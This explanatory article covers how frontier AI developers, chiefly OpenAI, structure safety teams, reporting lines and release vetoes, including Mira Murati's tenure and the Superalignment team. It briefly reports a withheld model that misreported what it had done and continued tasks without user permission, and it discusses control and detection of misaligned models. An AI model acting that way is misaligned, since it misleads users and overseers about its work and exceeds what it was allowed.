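# Chief technology officers and safety teams at frontier AI developers

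## Technical executives, safety teams and release decisions

Frontier AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each employs safety teams that study, test for and reduce the harm its models could do, and senior technical executives responsible for building those models and getting them to customers. Each company has to decide whether its safety teams report to those executives, and who can stop a model's release when a safety team objects.

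### From training to release

A developer begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection. Staff then shape the model's behaviour in post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it aligns the model to human preferences during post-training, "red-teams" the result (people attack it to find its failures), and adds measures to the product such as monitoring and enforcement.

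OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, when staff train and test it in sealed-off environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when people outside the company can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

An objection can come up before any of those reviews, during training. A model that can run code and use tools can do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring staff to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Under the procedure, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team has to answer it.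 Senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the file, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. They apply only to RL training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out, so they do not settle who may block a release.

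Once a run is under way, objections to it are based on monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

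OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the main document on testing, is a safety framework, or published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Staff run automated tests on each new frontier model in three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive checks, such as laboratory studies with human participants. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold needs them during development, and OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training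 as well as deployment.

Internal deployment raises different worries because the model leaves its sealed environment. Employees can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A safety team might accept a model for research but object to deploying it internally. OpenAI requires protection against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability.

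Before external release, staff write a second report, on safeguards. It lists each way the model could cause severe harm in the planned deployment, the measure meant to prevent it, how well that measure works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stricter conditions. The group takes account of what rival models already make possible. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but only if OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and its own safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's.

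Objections to a release can concern problems less severe than catastrophe. OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it continued with tasks without asking the user's permission.

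After release, staff watch for misuse, investigate incidents and can find that a safeguard has stopped working. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, requires the company to reassess a model covered by the EU AI Act when it has reasonable grounds to think that its earlier case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Other developers have broadly similar rules, though their policies differ a good deal in detail. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists as shared elements testing during training, before deployment and after deployment, and commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards do.

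### Four executive posts

A chief technology officer (CTO) is responsible for a company's technology. At a frontier developer, that description could fit almost any senior job, because the model is the research result, the technology and most of the product. Mira Murati, OpenAI's CTO until 2024, was responsible for research, product and partnerships, according to Observer. At Anthropic, the CTO's job is much closer to that of a head of engineering.

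The chief research officer leads the teams that design and train new models. In *Leadership updates* (2025), OpenAI gave that post to Mark Chen and asked him to "push the frontier in capability and safety".

A chief scientist sets scientific direction and often manages few teams. The role can be hard to distinguish from the research chief's. Jakub Pachocki was a director of research who led the development of GPT-4 before he became OpenAI's chief scientist, according to OpenAI's *Jakub Pachocki announced as Chief Scientist*. OODA Loop's *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI's research* calls him and Chen the company's "twin heads of research".

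The chief product officer decides what the company builds with its models and when customers get it, and is the executive most directly affected by a late launch. The Org, a site that collects organisation charts and is not always current, has listed all three of these posts separately at OpenAI, alongside a chief information security officer.

Titles shift as companies grow, so it is more useful to know which teams an executive manages. A young laboratory may need only one technical executive, while a company with hundreds of millions of users can split the same work among five or six. Much also depends on the chief executive. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO's role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025) reports that when OpenAI reshuffled its leadership in March 2025, it did not plan to replace Murati as chief technology officer, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, turned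 more of his attention to research and product. The title did not disappear entirely. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists an "enterprise CTO" among the people who left the company in April 2026, though that sounds like a much narrower job than Murati's. A laboratory that belongs to a large technology company may also share some of these functions with its parent.

### Five kinds of safety work

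"Safety" covers several jobs that require different skills and can fall under different executives. The last column below shows where each job could belong in a company, but does not describe any particular one.

| Kind of work | What the staff do | Who might manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Develop training methods that make models behave as intended and respond to human oversight | Chief research officer or chief scientist |
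| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Measure whether a model could help with, say, a biological or cyber attack | Head of safety, or a risk officer outside research |
| Safeguards in products | Build refusals, filters and limits on who gets access | Chief product officer |
| Enforcement against misuse | Investigate suspicious accounts, ban users, contact the police where necessary | Head of trust and safety, or general counsel |
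| Security of the model | Prevent theft of the model and control which systems it can reach | Chief information security officer |

Two teams can accurately report results that seem to conflict because they test different versions of the same model. The people who test for dangerous capabilities want to know the most that a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI therefore has them use a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available tools. For biological weapons, they test how much the model helps at five stages, from the initial idea through acquiring materials to releasing the weapon. The product team tests the version that customers will use, which does refuse requests. The first team may find that the model could help a novice make a known pathogen, while the second finds that the finished product refuses nearly all such requests, and both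 can be right. Whoever decides whether to release the model has to weigh both findings.

OpenAI also separates harm by a malicious user from harm by a misaligned model, one that pursues something its developers did not intend. For a malicious user, the company can try to show that the model resists attempts to talk it out of a refusal, that monitors will catch abuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it must instead show that the model cannot carry out the harmful task alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would detect and stop it, or that it lacks the permissions it would need. Product and enforcement staff do much of the work on malicious users, and alignment researchers and security engineers do most of the rest.

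Security supports all the other kinds of safety work. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, and a thief who copied them could run the model without being monitored or banned. OpenAI says it protects its unreleased weights with encryption, approval by several people and detailed access logs. Security staff also build the barriers that keep a model under test off the internet.

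Responsibility for safety work can move within a company, as it did at OpenAI. In 2023, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed Preparedness (its term for measuring severe risks), Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and Policy Research as separate teams. OpenAI said that by August 2026 its leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to the head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the company said this while disputing a Financial Times report that it had broken up the Preparedness team. The two accounts differ on whether a team still existed, but in both, senior specialists were responsible for the individual risks.

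### Reporting lines and decision rights

A reporting line is the chain of who manages whom. The manager at the top sets a team's budget, goals and pay, and usually decides whom it hires. A decision right is the authority to approve, delay or stop the training or release of a model. The two need not go together, though people often assume they do.

Suppose six people at a laboratory test whether models can help with biological weapons. They report to the chief research officer, but a separate risk officer, who manages none of them, must sign every release. In March the team finds that a new model gives a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen. The research chief thinks the finding is exaggerated and wants to launch on schedule, but the risk officer reads the report and refuses to sign, so the launch is delayed. In April the research chief halves the team's computing budget, which he can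 do without anyone's signature, and the next report the risk officer receives is much less detailed. If the team had reported to the risk officer and the research chief had signed releases, the team would have kept its budget, but the model would have launched in March.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines provide a real example of the same separation. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's safety teams report to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety. Yet the guidelines give the head of safety a personal veto over a frontier RL run, so she could on paper stop a run that the executive above her wanted to continue. They also make the senior leader of a training run answerable for its safety argument in performance reviews, which uses the reporting line to encourage care.

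People involved in release decisions can hold several kinds of power short of a veto. Under the 2025 framework, any OpenAI employee may raise a concern about a breach of the policy, and the Safety Advisory Group may make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on release and may do so without waiting for the group. The board may reverse that decision. Management briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, so the committee depends in part on those managers for what it knows.

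Outside evaluators can also supply information. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four organisations, including METR, access to internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such access helps outsiders find problems, but it does not by itself give anyone the right to stop a launch.

### Three recurring patterns

Some companies put one executive in charge of research, product and safety, as OpenAI did with Murati. That executive settles disagreements between safety and product teams unless somebody takes them to the chief executive or the board.

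Other developers place their safety teams inside research. The safety teams work alongside the people who train the models from early in development, and both groups report to the same executive. OpenAI returned to this arrangement in 2026. The Next Web reported that Chen told staff safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, and that critics responded that a team inside research has less leverage to delay a product.

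The remaining pattern is a separate officer with a formal role in the safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out that company's policy. The officer need not manage the researchers or testers who report findings. The officer's influence depends on whether they can block a release or only advise on it, whom they report to, and who can remove them. Companies can also combine the patterns, for example by keeping the safety teams inside research and giving an officer elsewhere the power to stop a release.

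## OpenAI under Mira Murati: one executive over research, product and safety

Mira Murati joined OpenAI in 2018, became its chief technology officer in May 2022 and announced her departure in September 2024. As CTO, she oversaw the people who trained OpenAI's models, the people who built products from them and many of those who checked them for dangers.

### What the job covered

Altman (2022) announced Murati's promotion to CTO in *OpenAI leadership team update*, writing that she had already led the company's research, product and partnership functions for 18 months. The new title therefore recognised work she had been doing since about the end of 2020. He particularly credited her with bringing those functions together to release DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. In the same reshuffle, co-founder Greg Brockman became president, a new post in which he concentrated on training the company's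 main models. Altman did not name a previous CTO.

Murati held narrower jobs at OpenAI before she became CTO. According to an undated biography from MIT Technology Review, she led the company's hardware strategy, managed its Reinforcement Learning and Safety research teams, and ran Product and Deployment. Short profiles can give the impression that she was CTO from the day she arrived. Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*, for example, puts her arrival in 2018 and her management of engineering, research, product and safety teams in a single sentence.

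Those earlier jobs help explain why descriptions of her responsibilities differ. Altman listed research, product and partnerships, while Fortune's 2023 profile, *Mira Murati*, described her as leading the research, product and safety teams. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI did not treat safety as a separate function in 2022. Staff did safety work either as research, as Murati's former team had, or as part of preparing products for customers, and she was in charge of both.

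Partnerships were also relevant to safety. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and used OpenAI's models in its products. Murati led the relationship for OpenAI and helped negotiate three agreements with Microsoft, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report that relays Forbes. She therefore dealt with both the partner that wanted new models and the staff who built and tested them.

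Murati did not control all of OpenAI's commercial work. In the 2022 reshuffle Brad Lightcap became chief operating officer, responsible for finance, legal, personnel and operations, and Altman asked him to work on commercial strategy with the teams that applied OpenAI's models. Staff who wanted to sell a product sooner could take their case to another senior executive. A Fortune investigation, *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), reported that Murati was often caught between the technical teams she oversaw and commercial teams eager to launch. It drew on interviews with current and former employees and others familiar with the company, all of whom asked for anonymity because they feared breaching non-disclosure clauses.

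### The safety teams under her

By the end of 2023 OpenAI had divided its safety work among several teams, including Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. Murati's authority over them probably varied a good deal.

Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems more capable than people. Sutskever was also a co-founder and a board member who could vote on whether to keep the chief executive, so it seems unlikely that he answered to Murati in any ordinary sense.

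Preparedness's place in the organization is less clear. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team in 2023. The Information reported that OpenAI moved him to a job on reasoning in 2024. The company told staff that he was taking a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who saw the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent. The Information described it as a different role within research, which suggests that Preparedness had also been part of research, and so somewhere below Murati. This doesn't establish who managed Mądry or who decided to move him, but the move shows that the company's leaders could replace the head of its catastrophic-risk team without changing any published rule about releases.

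Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, led the post-training team. The team was probably also part of Murati's organisation, since she oversaw the research and technical teams.

The best evidence of Murati's authority over safety staff is that they asked her for more time when they ran short, according to Kahn and colleagues.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Much of the evidence about OpenAI's early launches comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, filed in 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the company's non-profit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and the court heard Murati's evidence as a recorded deposition. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict concerned his claims about OpenAI's change of direction and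 did not settle which witnesses were right about particular safety reviews.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after Murati became CTO. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release with no communication to the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and has four children with him, so she was hardly a neutral witness. But thezvi, summarizing reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI #12*, also says that Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT in advance. The complaint was about who knew of the launch, so it is not evidence of whether the safety staff thought the product was ready.

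Murati was already unhappy about the pace of work in September 2022. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022, later evidence at the trial, which she apparently gave to Altman directly. In it, she complained of "constant panic" and of trying to do everything fast under continual pressure to change priorities. She wrote that the company's most-cited goal was to earn $100 million in revenue and that Altman thought it did not matter how. She asked him to come to her when he was unsure how work was going, and to arrange in-depth reviews until he understood the situation.

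Her request shows a weakness in putting one executive over so much. Murati could balance research, safety and product only if the chief executive worked through her. If he reassigned people himself or settled an argument with a team privately, she was still responsible for the result but no longer controlled the decision. According to thezvi's summary, Brockman reported to Murati but went around her to Altman when they disagreed. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar problem within the teams. Brockman had no fixed portfolio, joined projects late and sometimes uninvited, and pushed staff to work the same hours he did, and Murati often had to restrain him or calm the teams afterwards.

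OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the successor to ChatGPT's original model. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book.

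Microsoft also released GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the release among the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in 2023. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's artificial general intelligence (AGI) readiness team from 2021 to 2024, cited the release at the trial as an example of the company's shift from research towards products, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). She conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

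These accounts do not blame Murati for the release in India, although she led OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. The failure arose between the two companies, and her authority to hold back OpenAI's staff did not extend to Bing.

### The GPT-4 Turbo review

The clearest example of Murati acting on a safety review concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. By her account, Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked her in the deposition whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

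Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel and later became its chief strategy officer. His account did not match Altman's. She testified that she then made sure the model went through the board, to be safe.

Peters does not name the model in his report of the testimony. Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal, identified it as GPT-4 Turbo and described a screenshot, purportedly from Murati's Slack channel, in which Altman said the legal team had cleared it to skip review. OpenAI's lead counsel denied this. The details match so closely that both reports almost certainly concern the same incident.

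The accounts leave some doubt about whether the safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. In his summary of Hagey's reporting, thezvi refers to a decision not to take the model to the board, which he calls "not crazy" in itself. Murati swore that the model did go through the review. Her account deserves more weight because it is first-hand and under oath, while thezvi was summarising someone else's article and is openly critical of Altman. The two accounts may also describe different moments, if Altman first proposed skipping the review and Murati then insisted on it.

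When Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati and other former colleagues, Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports this answer but no specific reply about the safety board. Murati's testimony shows that Altman and Kwon told her different things, but on its own it doesn't prove that Altman knew his version was wrong. He might have misunderstood or garbled what OpenAI's lawyers had told him.

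Either way, the review depended on Murati's suspicion. She was responsible for the model's development and release, so she could send it for review without anyone's consent. But these accounts describe no rule that would have made the lawyers confirm their advice in writing, or that would have stopped the release if she had believed Altman. A busier CTO, or one who trusted him more, might have skipped the review in good faith.

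### November 2023

On 16 November 2023 four directors, Toner, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned to his job five days after the dismissal.

Murati had supplied much of the material behind the decision. According to some of the accounts Field collected, she gave Sutskever screenshots, records of text messages, and allegations about Altman's earlier management of Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Sutskever put his case to the board in a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. According to thezvi's summary, the memo's dozens of examples, which included the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, drew largely on screenshots from Murati's Slack channel. Toner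 testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

Murati has described her part more modestly. When the New York Times reported in March 2024 that she had played a pivotal role, she called the story an attempt by the previous board to "scapegoat" her with anonymous and misleading claims, according to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart*. Her lawyer denied that she had gone to the board to get Altman dismissed. She told staff that individual directors had contacted her and she had given them feedback, which Altman already knew because she had never been shy about sharing her views with him. The 2022 document supports her claim that Altman knew her views. Thezvi's summary adds that Altman had responded to her criticism by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, until she said that she would not share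 her feedback with the board.

These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Murati could have given directors damaging evidence about Altman's management without wanting them to remove him. At the trial she said she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed directors for a fuller justification. Her complaint, she testified, was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* has her accusing Musk of "creating chaos", but other reports of the deposition apply those words to Altman, which fits the rest of her evidence.)

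Whether safety caused Altman's dismissal was disputed from the first day. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Sutskever and others had disagreed with Altman about how quickly to commercialise the technology (Fortune, 2023). Lightcap told employees in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and attributed it to a breakdown in communication, according to Fortune's (2023) running account of the weekend. Murati testified that her own criticism was "completely management related", but one of her complaints was that Altman had given her false information about a safety review, which could worry directors even if they did not favour slower development.

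The widely repeated claim that Murati warned OpenAI's board of "a race to the bottom on safety" seems to be a mistake. *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down* (Brice, 2024) says she reportedly gave the board this warning, but according to Fortune's 2023 article, she said those words to Fortune, about competition between AI companies in general. The quote is weak evidence that she told directors OpenAI was cutting corners.

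Murati was interim chief executive for only a few days. At a meeting on the afternoon of the announcement, she told employees that she had known of the decision to remove Altman for about 12 hours before it was announced, and she promised to work with the other executives to bring him back. The other executives said they had learned of the decision when everyone else did. Some of Altman's supporters thought Murati should have warned him.

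Toner thought this was a failure of nerve. She testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could legitimise its decision, and did not understand that her own support would have legitimised it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realising that "she was the wind". She also complained that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with directors had contributed to the dismissal.

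According to thezvi's summary, the board told Murati, its new chief executive, very little. The directors did not explain why they had dismissed Altman, and they stayed quiet in public partly to protect her as a source. She had heard more by the early hours of Monday 20 November, when she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". He had asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she told him "very bad". She added that the board wanted a new chief executive that night and that it would not be her. The directors chose Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch.

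Murati now tried to hold the company together. In messages to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, she asked for a public statement of support for the staff and said it was very important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk). She was the first to sign a letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever also signed it. Altman returned, most of the directors who had removed him left the board, and Murati became CTO again. A law firm hired by the new board later concluded that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, but that nothing he had done required his removal.

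Murati defended her choices at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. She said she felt she had to act quickly once she realised the board's decision could be catastrophic for the company, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). The Next Web reported in *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* that she regretted not pushing harder for information, a better transition plan and more openness. When The Verge asked Altman why the board had lost trust in him, he replied that it would be "a better question for them".

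The directors needed Murati because her job was so broad. She saw how Altman dealt with researchers, product teams and lawyers, so she could supply evidence that an executive with a narrower role would have missed, and she was the obvious person to run the company if he left. But her responsibilities also gave her strong reasons to want him back. She was responsible for the researchers who were threatening to leave and for the partnership with Microsoft, whose chief executive had taken Altman's side. A safety officer with no products or partners to protect could more easily have kept supporting the board, but might also have known much less about what was going on.

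### GPT-4o and o1

Murati hosted the live presentation on 13 May 2024 at which OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, a model that could work with speech and images as well as text. According to people who spoke to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI's leaders wanted to present it before Google's developer conference the next day, where Google planned to show new AI features.

The safety teams had nine days to assess the model. They worked more than 20 hours a day, one source said, and pleaded with Murati for an extension. She had sometimes delayed launches when safety teams asked for more testing, even though the commercial teams objected, but this time she told the safety teams that the date could not change.

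By launch day the teams had not fully completed or verified their tests, though they had preliminarily judged GPT-4o safe to release. Afterwards, the source said, a safety researcher found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium" and had promised not to release a model rated "high". The researcher told colleagues that "high" might be correct.

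OpenAI rejected this account. A spokesperson said that the company had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process", that only its own safety and readiness processes determined release dates, and that the higher persuasion scores came from a flaw in the later tests. The company also said that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely.

The nine-day deadline is better supported than the disputed persuasion score. The Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of the timeline, and Fortune's reporters confirmed them with several people. In the reply Fortune quoted, OpenAI defended the process without giving a different number of days. Safe use by many people is some evidence against an obvious danger, but it cannot show what a longer test would have found before launch. The researcher's higher score does not prove that OpenAI released a model above its own limit,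 because the company disputed the method and Fortune's article does not describe the test in enough detail to judge.

According to the account, Murati told the safety teams that the timing could not change. It is unclear from the account whether she chose the date, agreed to it, or received it from Altman. If she chose it, one executive was deciding between two groups that both reported to her. But she may have been passing on Altman's decision, in which case the safety teams would have had to persuade him.

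The disagreement over o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before it answers, clearly extended above Murati to Altman. He pressed for a release almost as soon as training had finished, largely to show investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Many of Murati's teams believed that o1 was not ready and that nobody had properly turned it into a product. Some employees also thought it was not safe enough. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 despite these objections. According to the source, Zoph's post-training team was still refining the model weeks later, although it normally finished such work before a launch.

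OpenAI answered with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter and former US National Security Agency director Paul Nakasone. They said the release had demonstrated "rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. They responded more directly to concerns about safety than to the complaint that the model was inconsistent and unfinished. Those were separate objections, and safety staff and product staff could each have had reason to want a delay.

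Some OpenAI employees told Fortune's reporters that they were glad to see their most safety-minded colleagues leave, because they found them too academic and reluctant ever to release anything. They would probably have considered Murati's earlier delays too generous.

### The benefits and limits of a shared superior

Because Murati oversaw research, product and safety, a safety team that wanted a delay had to convince only her. She had once managed safety research, so she understood the technical work, and she could change the schedule because she also ran the product teams. Under separate chiefs, the same request might have needed two executives to agree, or gone to Altman, who wanted to launch sooner in at least one known case. The reported delays are the best evidence that this arrangement could favour safety. The report gives neither the names of the models nor the length of the delays,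 so nobody outside the company can tell whether she held back important releases for months or minor ones for a few days.

Murati's combined role also made it easier for her to act on doubts. When Altman's account of the legal advice did not match Kwon's, she could put the model through review herself. A head of safety without authority over the release would have had to ask someone else to delay it.

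But the arrangement left Murati to decide, case by case, how much testing was enough. She had agreed to earlier delays, but when the GPT-4o teams asked for more time, she refused. Fortune's reporters describe no minimum testing period that the teams could have invoked and no body that could have heard an appeal. The preliminary finding was favourable, and she may have reasonably thought that a few more days would change little. She was also responsible for the launch and would present it herself. It is hard to know how much each consideration influenced her, and a manager in that position may not know either.

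OpenAI grew from fewer than 800 employees when Altman was dismissed to nearly 1,800 by the autumn of 2024. Many of the new employees worked in product management, sales and other commercial jobs, so more of the people pressing Murati for decisions wanted to launch products.

Splitting the job might not have changed the decisions. An independent safety chief who could only advise would have lost the argument over o1, as Murati's teams did, because Altman was above everyone involved. An officer with the power to block a launch could have insisted on finished tests for GPT-4o, but might have accepted the preliminary finding and approved the launch. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute is a better argument for a formal rule, because if every new model had been required to go to the safety board, Altman's remark about the lawyers would have been irrelevant.

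Murati has since moved towards that view. At the June 2026 conference she avoided saying whether she still trusted Altman, and said she worried less about any leader's character than about the lack of structural checks across the industry. She argued that good people make bad decisions and that well-meaning organisations drift. She now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so she has an interest in how people see OpenAI, but her criticism applies equally to her old job there.

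### The departures of September 2024

Murati announced on 25 September 2024 that she was leaving "to create the time and space to do my own exploration". In her note to staff, she thanked Altman and Brockman for trusting her "to lead the technical organization". Fortune (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that she had run much of OpenAI's day-to-day operations.

Zoph and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, resigned the same day. Altman said the three had decided independently and amicably, and that the company had announced the departures together to hand over smoothly to new leaders. He admitted that such changes are not usually "so abrupt".

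Some employees speculated that Altman had considered Murati disloyal since November 2023, or that investors disliked having a senior executive who did not fully support him. Kahn and colleagues thought that the arguments over launches and the trouble with Brockman had taken a toll on her. Murati's spokesperson denied that stress or management problems had played any part in her departure, and said that after some "big wins" she had felt it was the right time to go. In these accounts, none of the three has publicly tied the resignations to a safety dispute, and the timing, two weeks after o1's release, is not enough to establish one.

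The departures still removed much of the chain of command for raising safety objections. Sutskever and Leike had left in May, and nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned within six months, according to Kahn and colleagues. Now the CTO, the chief research officer and the head of post-training were leaving too, and Altman told employees that he would oversee the technical staff himself for the time being.

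## OpenAI's Superalignment team under the chief scientist

Seniority and distance from launch dates were not enough to protect the Superalignment team, which OpenAI closed after less than eleven months. Sutskever led the team from outside the product organisation and had a seat on the board. The team worked on AI systems that did not yet exist, whereas the safety staff who asked Murati for more time were testing models that she was about to launch.

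### The four-year plan

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who was already head of alignment, announced the team in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. They wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. The usual way to align a model was to have people rate its answers and train it on the ratings. Sutskever and Leike expected this to fail once models became too capable for people to judge their work.

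The team proposed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research, and then run it on a very large scale. To trust such a system, they first needed a training method for tasks that people find hard to evaluate. For example, one model might help a person check another's work, while researchers studied how well the training generalised to tasks that nobody could check. Next, they would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. Finally, they would train some models to be misaligned on purpose and test whether their methods detected them.

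Leike and Sutskever gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. They would count these as solved only if they could convince other machine learning and safety researchers. They called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not promise to reach it.

Most of OpenAI's existing alignment team joined Superalignment, along with researchers from elsewhere in the company, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Other staff continued to work on the risks of current products, including misuse, bias and disinformation. Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, described Superalignment as a check on the researchers developing OpenAI's AI. But the founding announcement set out only a research programme and gave the team no power to stop a training run or a launch. Any influence over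 other teams would have to come from its findings and Sutskever's standing.

### Why the team needed computing power

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Leike said at the time that 20% was "not a small amount".

Alignment researchers of this kind need chips for most of their work. To find out whether a method detects misaligned models, they have to train one, try the method on it, and repeat the experiment with variations. Small models need less computing power, but results from them may not hold for large ones. The last stage of the plan, which involved many automated researchers, would have needed even more computing power. The same GPUs can also train the company's next model or serve its customers, so a generous allocation to Superalignment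 would have left less for other teams.

Sutskever and Leike did not control their team's allocation of computing power. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI set each team's computing budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects. When the company turned down the Superalignment team's requests, Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team. According to Kahn's sources, Murati and others took part in those decisions.

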